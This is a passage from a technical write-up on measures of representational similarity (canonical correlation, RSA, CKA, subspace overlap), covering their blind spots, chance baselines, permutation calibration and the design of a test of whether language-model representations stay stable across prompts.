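The stretch turns raisin into (2, 4, 0, 0). Raisin is now 8 from crepe but still 4 from ukulele, so the shortest distances have become the middle ones and the rank correlation drops to 0.5. The canonical correlations stay at 1 because a refitted readout can divide the second activation by four. The subspace overlap doesn't change either, because the activations still lie in the same plane, but it would be 0 if only one component were kept per context.

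Swapping raisin and crepe doesn't change the first activation's pattern over the items, but it changes the second's from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (−1, 1, 1, −1). The old and new versions of the second pattern are uncorrelated, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. With only four items, two planes always have one canonical correlation of 1, so the mean can't go below 0.5. The swap also exchanges raisin's distances to ukulele and moon, and does the same to crepe's, so RSA falls to 0.5. Subspace overlap stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on which item is at which point.

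The information is still there after the swap, even though the canonical correlation is lower. The swap has the same effect as reversing the second activation for foods only. A nonlinear readout could check whether an item is a food and then undo the reversal, but a linear one can't.

### Perfect scores with a broken readout

The last two changes are the most worrying for anyone who wants to reuse a probe, because they can make the probe fail while all three measures still give a perfect score. For example, suppose a food probe reads the first activation and classifies positive values as food. It originally outputs 2, 2, −2 and −2, which is correct for all four words. After the sign reversal, it outputs −2, −2, 2 and 2, so every answer is wrong. If a prompt instead adds (5, 0, 0, 0) to every word's activations, the outputs are 7, 7, 3 and 3, and the probe classifies everything as food.

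None of the three measures detects the sign reversal. In canonical correlation, the refitted weights change sign too. RSA depends on distances, which a reflection preserves, and subspace overlap is unchanged because a direction and its opposite span the same line.

Centring removes the constant vector. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that subtracting each model's mean and normalising consistently raised the measured alignment between models. Subtracting the mean makes sense when comparing models whose offsets are unrelated, but not when reusing a probe with a fixed threshold.

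Both kinds of change occur in real language models. For example, Lampinen and colleagues saw the factuality direction reverse during a conversation. Other calculations easily detect both changes. Comparing the two contexts' means before centring reveals the shift, and correlating the first activation with itself across contexts gives −1 after the reversal.

The measures can also miss the loss of a component. If a prompt sets the second activation to zero, the distinction between raisin and crepe disappears. The overlap is still 1, as in the earlier examples of containment, and the mean canonical correlation is also 1. RSA is 0.87 and CKA is 0.97.

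### Reading a pattern of scores

Real changes often occur together. For example, moving and stretching the four items gives scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table below lists possible causes of each pattern of scores. "High" and "low" are relative to the chance baseline and to the score for two samples from the same context.

| Canonical correlation | RSA | Overlap | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
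| high | high | high | No change, a constant shift, a sign reversal, a rotation within the subspace, or a lost component |
| high | high | low | The same geometry along different directions |
| high | low | high | Some directions within the subspace have stretched or shrunk |
| high | low | low | Different directions, with different relative strengths |
| low | high | high | The dominant patterns are the same, but weaker ones have changed along the same directions |
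| low | high | low | The dominant patterns are the same, but weaker ones have changed and the directions differ |
| low | low | high | The items have moved around within the same subspace, or the rows are mispaired |
| low | low | low | Little shared linear structure, or too much noise to find it |

The scores in the table aren't enough to identify a cause. Accidentally sorting the items differently in one context produces scores that look just like those of a model that has reorganised its concepts within a fixed subspace, so it makes sense to rule out a sorting error first.

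Two rows have a low canonical correlation but high RSA. This can happen when the contexts share only a dominant component, as in the earlier example.

### What the scores imply about decodable information

The link that Harvey and colleagues established between canonical correlation and the average agreement of linear readouts comes from a more general result that also covers CKA. Each item i has a target number $z_i$, and the readout weights w maximise

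$$\frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2} w^\top (aC + bI)\, w$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The first term is larger when the readout agrees with the target. The penalty on large outputs has strength a, and the penalty on large weights has strength b. With a = 1 and b = 0, this is ordinary least squares, and the normalised average agreement is the mean squared canonical correlation. With a = 0 it is linear CKA. With a = 1 and a positive b, it is ridge regression.

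In the stretched example, the target (1, 0, 0, −1) contrasts raisin with moon and is an equal mix of the food pattern and the second pattern. Least squares reproduces this target exactly in both contexts. The readout behind CKA does not, because it weights each activation by its covariance with the target without correcting for the activation's variance. Its output mixes the two patterns in a ratio of 4 to 1 before the stretch and 1 to 4 after it. The cosine similarity between these outputs is 8/17, or 0.47, which is also the CKA of the two contexts. So when canonical correlation stays high and CKA falls, the same information is available, but a readout limited to small weights would emphasise a different part of it.

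An average over tasks may not apply to the task a researcher cares about. After raisin and crepe swap places, the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5, but both contexts predict the food target perfectly. For a target that follows the original second activation, one context predicts it perfectly and the other not at all. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst agreement over all targets of unit length. The worst case is of little use when there are more items than dimensions, because neither context can then predict every target, and there is always one that both fail to predict, so even identical contexts score 0.

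This theory fits a new readout in each context, so it does not guarantee that a readout from one context will still work after the sign reversal or the shift. Its targets are also random and uncorrelated across items, unlike those in most real tasks. Testing a food probe is a more direct way to find out whether "food" remains decodable than averaging over every possible labelling.

Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation, is stricter. Harvey and colleagues prove that readouts are similar on average when this distance is small, but they can also be similar when it is large. Under their normalisation, the squared distance runs from 0 to 2. At a value of 1, the average squared disagreement between readouts is 0.5 to 1.5 if the difference between the contexts has a participation ratio of 2, but only 0.02 to 0.06 if the ratio is 50. The lower range doesn't necessarily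 mean closer agreement, because the readouts shrink too. Those from a context with 50 equal dimensions have an average squared size of only 0.02.

*GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) defines the distance between two representations as the largest difference between the predictions of ridge regressions fitted to them. With any positive ridge penalty, the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection relates the representations. Without a penalty, any invertible linear map between them also gives a distance of zero, as in CCA. In the four-item example, a ridge regression with a penalty of 1 recovers half of a target along the second axis before the stretch and 94% of it afterwards.

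Almudévar and Ortega tested how the similarity of two layers relates to whether a classifier can use one in place of the other, using 12,459 pairs of layers from image networks. They fitted a map from one layer's activations to another's and passed the result to the second network's existing classifier. When a map could reconstruct the second layer almost perfectly, the classifier nearly always kept more than 95% of its accuracy. The classifier often kept its accuracy even when reconstruction was poor, presumably because it needed only part of the information. CKA and RSA closely tracked how well rotation and rescaling could reconstruct a layer (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), while SVCCA tracked it less closely (0.65).

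This guarantee depends on the fitted map. In the sign-reversal example, the map would flip the first activation back before the classifier was applied, whereas a frozen probe is applied without that correction. Almudévar and Ortega also recommend fitting maps in both directions. This would reveal the lost component, because the original context predicts the reduced one perfectly, but the reduced one explains only 80% of the variance in the original.

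### Testing the measures on known differences

A measure's invariances determine which changes it must ignore, but not how strongly it responds to other changes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) examines how PWCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance respond to different changes. By the paper's criteria, a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it responds little to changes that don't.

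One test of specificity compared the layers of BERT models that differed only in random seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better, and Procrustes distance fell between the two.

One sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the measured distance from the original representation exceeded the distance between representations from two models trained with different random seeds. Before any deletion, a probe classifying film reviews by sentiment was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

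| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did poorly because the largest components dominate its score, which is also why the score was 0.97 in the four-item example when the second activation vanished.

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitive tests with a quantitative one. They took the most accurate representation in a set as the reference. For each of the others, they measured its distance from the reference and how much less accurate it was, then computed the rank correlation between these two quantities across the set.

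| What varied | Accuracy measured on | PWCCA | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.204 | 0.243 | 0.227 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.122 |

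The results for sentences with misleading word overlap complicate the specificity test. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed ranged from 0 to nearly 60% accuracy on these sentences, and PWCCA tracked the differences best, so some of its sensitivity to seeds was justified. Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure overall, but no measure predicted performance on antonyms or numbers well.

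A larger benchmark came from Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity falls as networks' accuracies or outputs diverge. Three check whether a measure can group networks by how they were trained: with randomised labels, with artificial shortcuts to the answer, or with altered training data. The last checks whether nearby layers score as more similar than distant ones. These are the results for BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews, where higher is better:

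| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.33 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| Output difference | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Randomised labels | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Shortcuts | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Altered training data | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Layer order | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly but was the weakest of the four on every other test. Its negative score for output difference means it tended to rate models as more alike when their outputs differed more. The figures for accuracy and output are uncertain, because the 45 pairs come from only ten models and so aren't independent.

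CKA ranked first across all the language tests in ReSi, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The benchmark includes an "eigenspace overlap score", which is easily confused with subspace overlap. This score compares subspaces of sample space, so ReSi provides no evidence about overlap in feature space. For contexts with equal dimensions, the score equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

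*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well measures could separate 35 image models into families with the same architecture and training method. Separation was calculated as the gap between average within-family and between-family similarity, divided by the typical spread of the similarity scores. RSA did best with 3.95, followed by CKA with 3.91, while linear regression from one model to another separated the families less well. This criterion favours strict measures, because a flexible map removes some of the differences between families. Someone who only wants to know whether two models contain the same linear information may want those differences removed.

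*From Layers to Networks* (2026) still evaluates its new measures on ReSi and on a benchmark in the style of Ding and colleagues. Results on these benchmarks apply only loosely to stability across prompts, because the benchmarks compare different networks or different layers but never the same layer of one model under two prompts.

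## How dimensionality and sample size change the scores

Canonical correlation, GCCA and CKA can all give high scores to unrelated representations when there are many dimensions and few items, but RSA is largely unaffected. For two 100-dimensional contexts, chance alone produces a top canonical correlation of 0.8 when there are 500 items, whereas the same score from 10,000 items is strong evidence of shared information.

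### Canonical correlations between unrelated contexts

Suppose that two contexts have p and q dimensions after any truncation. Centring removes one dimension from sample space, so each context's patterns span a subspace of an (n − 1)-dimensional space. If the contexts are unrelated, the subspaces have random orientations relative to each other. The argument behind the chance baseline for subspace overlap then applies, with n − 1 in place of the number of activations:

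$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{mean } \rho^2\right] = \frac{\max(p, q)}{n-1}$$

This holds when neither dimension exceeds n − 1. The same effect inflates R² in ordinary regression, where q random predictors explain on average q/(n − 1) of the variance in any centred target.

With p = q = 100 and n = 500, the baseline is 100/499, or 0.20. It is 0.10 with 1,000 items and 0.01 with 10,000. Other summaries have higher baselines. For large random subspaces with p + q below n − 1, the largest canonical correlation is approximately

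$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{c_p(1-c_q)} + \sqrt{c_q(1-c_p)}, \qquad c_p = \frac{p}{n-1}, \quad c_q = \frac{q}{n-1}$$

In the example with 500 items, this comes to 0.80, and the mean unsquared correlation is about 0.39.

More items make the scores more accurate if the number of dimensions stays fixed. In that case, the error in each sample correlation is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, according to the review *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024). But doubling both the items and the components leaves the baseline unchanged.

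A researcher also cannot choose the number of components by looking for the highest correlations. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) proves that keeping more principal components never lowers any of the sample canonical correlations. The larger subspace contains every pattern in the smaller one, so the best match cannot get worse. The paper instead chooses the number of components and the number of correlated signals jointly, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

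### Fewer items than dimensions

Two subspaces of dimensions p and q must share at least one direction if p + q exceeds the dimension of the space containing them. With n items, that dimension is n − 1, so when p + q exceeds n − 1, at least p + q − (n − 1) canonical correlations equal exactly 1. With 300 components per context and 500 items, at least 101 of the 300 correlations equal 1, whatever the data.

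When either context has n − 1 independent dimensions, all the canonical correlations are 1. This happens in the running example, which has 1,000 descriptions and 4,096 activations.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that no summary of the correlations can fix this. Suppose X and Y are two representations of the same n items, with the same number of activations, and both have rank n. Then some invertible matrix A satisfies XA = Y. A measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Y the same similarity to any third representation, even if X and Y are unrelated. With centred data, the same holds at rank n − 1. Avoiding this requires giving up some of the invariance, for example by truncating, adding a ridge term or using CKA.

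Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether each measure could match the layers of image networks that differed only in their random initialisation. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the mean squared canonical correlation and 1.4% for the mean canonical correlation. Guessing among the nine layers would be correct about 11% of the time.

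Chance similarity may explain part of the failure. If we count every value in a layer's feature maps, the first two layers have 16,384 activations each, while some later layers have 2,304. With the 50,000 training images, the mean squared canonical correlation between unrelated layers would be 0.33 if one of them is among the first two, but only 0.05 if both have 2,304 activations. Layers throughout the network would therefore tend to match the widest layers.

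The same test on Transformers supports this explanation. It used layers of equal width and 75,804 tokens. Mean squared canonical correlation identified the right sublayer 88 to 95% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer the researchers recorded the activations, compared with 74 to 96% for linear CKA. The layers of a language model's residual stream also have equal widths, so canonical correlation is a reasonable choice for comparing them if there are enough items.

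### GCCA with three or more contexts

MAXVAR takes the leading eigenvectors of M, the sum of K projectors. Each projector has trace p, so the trace of M is Kp. Spread over the n − 1 dimensions of centred sample space, this gives a mean eigenvalue of

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{Kp}{n-1}$$

With three contexts, 100 dimensions each and 500 items, the mean is 0.60. The mean is the same whether the contexts are identical or unrelated. Agreement only makes the eigenvalues more unequal, so a researcher has to compare the leading eigenvalue with what chance would produce. For large random subspaces, the leading eigenvalue is approximately

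$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \left(\sqrt{1-c} + \sqrt{(K-1)\,c}\right)^2, \qquad c = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

as long as c is below 1 − 1/K. For two contexts, it reduces to 1 plus the largest canonical correlation. For the three unrelated contexts, it gives 2.33 out of a possible 3. Because this exceeds K − 1, each context's R² must be at least 0.33, even though the regressions are fitting noise. With ten unrelated contexts, the leading eigenvalue is about 5 out of 10.

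Once each context has n − 1 dimensions, all the eigenvalues equal K, so any set of orthonormal patterns is an equally good consensus.

A small ridge term breaks this tie but barely lowers the eigenvalues. If every squared singular value σ² is at least 99κ, the shrinkage factors σ²/(σ² + κ) are all at least 0.99, so all the eigenvalues lie between 0.99K and K even for unrelated contexts. To first order,

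$$M_\kappa \approx K I - \kappa \sum_{c=1}^{K} (X_c X_c^\top)^{-1}$$

where I and the inverses act on centred sample space. The leading patterns are the ones that avoid low-variance components in every context. Suppose that three contexts share the same component patterns and κ = 1. A pattern with σ² = 400 in all three has an eigenvalue of 2.993. A pattern with σ² = 10,000 in two contexts and 10 in the third gets 2.909, because its one weak context costs more than its two strong ones gain.

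A very large ridge reverses that order. The regularised projectors become proportional to $X_c X_c^\top$, and GCCA becomes principal component analysis of the contexts' activations placed side by side, so the pattern that is strong in two contexts comes first. The ridge therefore affects which patterns count as shared. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, ridge CCA on two contexts runs from canonical correlation at κ = 0 to linear CKA as κ grows. They advise against ridge CCA for exploratory work, partly because choosing κ by cross-validation would make the score depend on the number of items.

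### CKA depends on effective dimensionality

CKA has a chance baseline too, and a short calculation gives it exactly. CKA compares the dot-product matrices $K_A$ and $K_B$ of two contexts. Shuffling the items of context B rearranges the entries of $K_B$ without changing its norm. Averaged over all shuffles, the numerator $\operatorname{tr}(K_A K_B)$ becomes $\operatorname{tr}(K_A)\operatorname{tr}(K_B)/(n-1)$. Dividing by the norms gives

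$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A \cdot \text{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

where PR is the participation ratio of each context's variances, computed on the items in the sample.

In the earlier four-word example, prompts A and C have participation ratios of 1.49 and 1.08, so the chance level (the average CKA for randomly paired words) is high, at 0.42. Their actual CKA is lower, at 0.28.

If all d activations are independent and have equal variance, the participation ratio in a sample of n items is about nd/(n + d), and chance CKA is about d/(n + d). Chance CKA is then 0.5 when there are as many activations as items, and 0.80 for 4,096 activations and 1,000 items. But hidden states usually vary along far fewer directions than they have activations. With a participation ratio of 10, chance CKA for 1,000 items is only 0.01.

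Two layers of the same width can therefore have different baselines. CKA between prompts will tend to be higher in the layer that spreads its variance over many more directions, even if the prompts have no more in common there.

Noise raises the baseline for the same reason. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) added noise of equal strength in every direction to a model's averaged token representations. Ordinary CKA rose, although the noise had destroyed meaningful structure. Debiased CKA did not show this increase.

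The inflation doesn't disappear when the contexts really do share something. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider pairs of representations in which corresponding activations have a correlation of ρ. The true CKA is ρ², but for a fixed number of items the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows. For finite widths it is approximately

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d + \rho^2 n}{d + n}$$

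With ρ = 0.5, the true value is 0.25, but the measured value is 0.625 when d = n and 0.92 when d = 8n. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus the chance level recovers the true value. When d = n, the chance level is 0.5, so the corrected value is (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

### Why RSA stays near zero

RSA correlates two lists of distances, and correlation subtracts the mean of each list. When we shuffle the items of one context, each distance is equally likely to land on any pair, so each pair's deviation from the mean averages to zero over all shuffles. The average RSA is therefore exactly zero, with Pearson or Spearman correlation and at any width.

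Gröger and colleagues found that RSA's raw scores on unrelated data stayed near zero and did not drift as the width increased. They report this in an appendix as the exception to their main text's prediction that measures built on all pairwise distances have a baseline that grows with width. The main text refers to that appendix for confirmation.

CKA differs from RSA here because its matrices include each item's dot product with itself. These diagonal entries are positive in both contexts, so they raise the score even when the representations are unrelated. Debiased CKA sets them to zero and adjusts the centring to match. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tested both versions on random matrices. Ordinary CKA rose as the number of features grew relative to the number of samples, while the debiased version correctly showed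 no similarity.

Another option is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, it finds the k closest items in each context and computes the fraction that the two sets share. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

The table compares these baselines for unrelated contexts with 500 items and 100 dimensions of equal variance each.

| Measure | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|
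| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.20 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.39 |
| Largest canonical correlation | 0.80 |
| Leading GCCA eigenvalue, three contexts | 2.33 of 3 |
| Linear CKA | 0.17 |
| RSA | 0 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.02 |

### Calibrating with permutations

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that needs no formula for the baseline:

1. Compute the observed score, $s_{\text{obs}}$.
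2. Shuffle the items of one context and compute the score again. Repeat this B times.
3. Pool the observed score with the B shuffled ones and sort them. The threshold τ is the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(B + 1)⌉ from the bottom.
4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

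With B = 200 and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st of 201 scores. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The paper recommends at least 200 shuffles. These take little computation for CKA, because each shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of a matrix the researcher has already computed.

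In tests on unrelated synthetic data, raw CKA increased with the ratio of dimensions to items, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The data had 128 to 4,096 items and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, and were drawn from normal and heavy-tailed distributions. The false positive rate stayed at or below the nominal 5%. When the data shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly as the signal became stronger.

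Unlike CKA, mean canonical correlation peaked when the number of dimensions (d) was close to the number of items (n) and then fell. The fall probably comes from dividing by d. Beyond the peak, n − 1 correlations are exactly 1, so their sum stays fixed while d grows. The lower mean is therefore not a sign that the method works again with very wide representations. PWCCA approached its maximum instead of falling, and SVCCA hardly changed with width because it first reduces each representation to a few components.

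The effect of width also appeared in real image models. Gröger and colleagues compared models of different widths within the same family, using the same 1,024 images. The CKA threshold from the shuffles had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two models.

### Searching for the best layer

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Even when the models are unrelated, the highest of many scores exceeds their average, and deeper models have more layer pairs to compare. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess grows at most in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where σ describes the spread of the chance scores and M is the number of layer pairs.

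If scores are independent and normally distributed, the maximum is about 1 standard deviation above the mean with two layers per model (4 pairs) and about 4 standard deviations above it with 128 layers per model (16,384 pairs). Neighbouring layers in a real model resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller.

How much a search adds to the score depends mostly on the number of items. The standard deviation of CKA across shuffles is at most about √2/n. With 1,000 items, even the search over 16,384 pairs would add less than 0.01, far less than width can add. With 100 items, it would add up to about 0.06. A search can also favour the layers with the highest baseline, a separate problem that can be larger.

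The maximum score across pairs of layers is still inflated if each pair is calibrated separately, so the shuffled runs have to include the search for the maximum. Each run shuffles the items once, applies that shuffle to every layer of one model, recomputes all the scores and keeps the highest. The threshold then comes from these maxima. The same rule applies within one model, for example when a study reports the layer at which representations from two prompts are most similar.

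### Do larger models converge?

Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and another text. More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, so chance similarity could produce the same trend.

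The test used 1,024 images paired with text, 12 language models and 17 image models, which makes 204 pairs. The ratio of dimensions to items ranged from 0.19 to 8. For each pair, the researchers took the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. They then correlated this score with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
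| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper concludes that global convergence largely disappears, while models do converge on which items are neighbours. The evidence for convergence on neighbours is solid, since neighbour overlap has a chance level of only 0.01 here and calibration hardly changes the overlap. The loss of global convergence is less clear, because a correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but is not zero. The drop for debiased CKA is also hard to attribute to width, which debiasing had already corrected for.

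The figures also depend on which models are in the sample. The RV coefficient is identical to linear CKA on centred data, yet its correlation with capability fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on a smaller set of 48 pairs involving only one family of image models.

Calibrating the scores with shuffles weakened the trend between similarity and capability, but all 204 model pairs were still significantly similar by both CKA and neighbour overlap.

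Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near 0. This is weak evidence because, with a narrow enough kernel, every item is similar only to itself, so both kernel matrices are close to the identity. The participation ratio is then close to n − 1 and the chance level is close to 1, whether or not the distances agree. With wider kernels, significant similarity remained.

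### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores the sizes. This measure builds a minimum spanning tree for each representation, which is the set of n − 1 links with the smallest total length that connects all n items, and computes the fraction of links that two trees share.

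You et al. used the same 1,024 items, number of model pairs and calibration, including the search over layers. Tree overlap increased with model capability, as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

However, a minimum spanning tree partly reflects local structure. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the correlation between the two measures therefore follows from how they are constructed.

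The more informative part of the study adds distances gradually. Each link or neighbour that two models share gets a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log D_X - \log D_Y \rvert}{t}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after scaling, and t sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01.

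| Tolerance t | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A lower tolerance shrinks every weight, so some loss is inevitable. You et al. put more emphasis on the finding that similarity increased less with model capability as the tolerance fell, for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that models converge much more in which items are related than in the distances between them.

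The distances may still agree fairly well. If every shared neighbour had the same mismatch, retaining 85.6% at t = 1 would imply that the distances differ by about 17%, and retaining 39.2% at t = 0.1 would imply a difference of about 10%. A tolerance of 0.01 is very strict by comparison.

These results concern separately trained models. A single model has the same width and depth under every prompt, so they can't produce a trend across prompts. Effective dimensionality and the number of items can still vary between conditions, and they affect the baseline in the same way.

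### Biases that lower the scores

Scores can also be too low. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) studies comparisons between artificial networks and brains, where researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons. It treats the stimuli as fixed and the recorded neurons as a random sample from a larger population.

With few neurons, each estimated pattern over the stimuli is a mixture of several true patterns. The strongest patterns survive best, while weaker ones blend together until they are unrecognisable. If we model the sample as N random projections of the population, CKA between the sample and its own population is approximately

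$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\text{PR} + 1)/N}}$$

where PR is the population's participation ratio. With a participation ratio of 20, the score is 0.95 for 200 neurons but only 0.70 for 20, although the true similarity is 1.

Recording only a few neurons can change which of two models looks more like the brain. In a simulation with 200 stimuli, one model shared the brain's three strongest patterns and another shared the next three. The second model had the higher true similarity, measured by canonical correlation on the top ten components. With only 30 neurons, the first model scored higher because sampling had distorted the weaker patterns more.

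To correct for this, Kang and colleagues estimate the population's variances by assuming a power law, calculate how much sampling would mix the patterns, and then search for the population similarities that best explain the observed ones. In simulations with a true similarity of 1, the method came close to 1 with about 20 neurons. They also applied it to 20 of 103 recorded neurons from V2, an area of the visual cortex, where it gave higher similarities than the raw scores for all the models. The true values for V2 are unknown, so this result shows the size of the correction but not its accuracy.

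Language-model researchers can record every activation, so they meet this problem only if they analyse a subset. Noise is more relevant to them. It lowers the score by weakening real agreement, but it also raises the effective dimensionality, which raises the baseline of ordinary CKA. With 1,000 items, strong noise in 4,096 directions would push ordinary CKA towards 0.80 and debiased CKA towards 0.

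Noise in the training data is different, because it changes the representations themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on independent noisy datasets. They measured alignment by how well an item's nearest neighbour in one network predicts closeness in the other. For two-layer linear networks with more training examples than input dimensions, they derive the correlation between the directions that the two networks learn:

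$$\rho = \frac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \dfrac{1}{r - 1}}$$

Here SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the training data and r is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.83 at r = 2, 0.33 at r = 1.1 and zero at r = 1. As r drops below 1, the correlation rises again at first, and a separate formula gives 0.36 at r = 0.5.

Alignment is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Image classifiers trained with partly random labels showed a similar dip, although their alignment did not reach zero. These low scores are correct because the networks learned different representations, so no statistical correction should remove them.

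### What a permutation null leaves uncorrected

Gröger and colleagues compared analytic corrections with permutations on synthetic data with 1,024 items and found almost the same results for CKA. Debiased CKA is faster and needs no threshold. Permutations also work for measures with no known analytic correction, and they can include every step of the analysis, such as truncation, ridge terms and the choice of layer.

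An analytic correction also has to match how the data were sampled. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) derives the bias of CKA when both the items and the activations are small samples from larger populations. In Gröger and colleagues' tests with a shared signal, an estimator from that paper stayed near its maximum at every width. Gröger and colleagues explain that the estimator corrects for dependence between activations, which their synthetic data did not have.

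Permutation calibration can't correct scores that are too low because of noise or missing neurons, since the calibrated score is never higher than the raw one. It also fails when the measure is saturated. If each context has n − 1 dimensions, every canonical correlation is 1 before and after shuffling, so the threshold is also 1 and the formula becomes 0/0.

Shuffling also destroys any similarity that comes from the inputs themselves, so the calibrated score counts it as real. For example, the CKA of 0.99 between the two random image networks described earlier would look highly significant when compared with scores from shuffled images. When Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which lacks the resemblances found among real images and texts.

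Finally, the method works only for measures that depend on how items are paired. Subspace overlap doesn't, so shuffling the items leaves it unchanged and the threshold equals the observed score. The calibrated overlap would then be zero for any raw overlap below 1, and undefined (0/0) for two identical contexts.

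## Designing a stability test

A stability score needs two reference points: the score that unrelated contexts would get, and the score that two estimates of the same context would get. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 short descriptions and a model with 4,096 activations per hidden state, and puts each of these instructions before every description:

| Prompt | Instruction | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which word does this describe? | naming |
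| 2 | What is the word for this? | naming |
| 3 | Name the thing described here. | naming |
| 4 | Could a person eat this? | edibility |
| 5 | Would this fit in a shoebox? | size |
| 6 | Is this usually found indoors? | location |

Prompts 1 to 3 are naming prompts that paraphrase each other, so switching between them should change the representation little. The six prompts form 15 pairs: three pairs of naming prompts, three pairs of questions, and nine pairs with one of each. If the representation depends on the task, it should be more similar between two paraphrases than between a paraphrase and a question. Without paraphrases, the researcher couldn't distinguish the effect of a new task from the effect of any new wording.

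Prompts 4 to 6 all take yes-or-no answers, so a difference between them and the naming prompts could come from the answer format. A fourth question with a one-word answer, such as "What is this made of?", would help check whether it does.

The last token should also be the same in all six prompts. This is easy to get wrong when comparing models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, one model's chat template added an opening marker for its reasoning, so the recorded token came after that marker instead of directly after the prompt.

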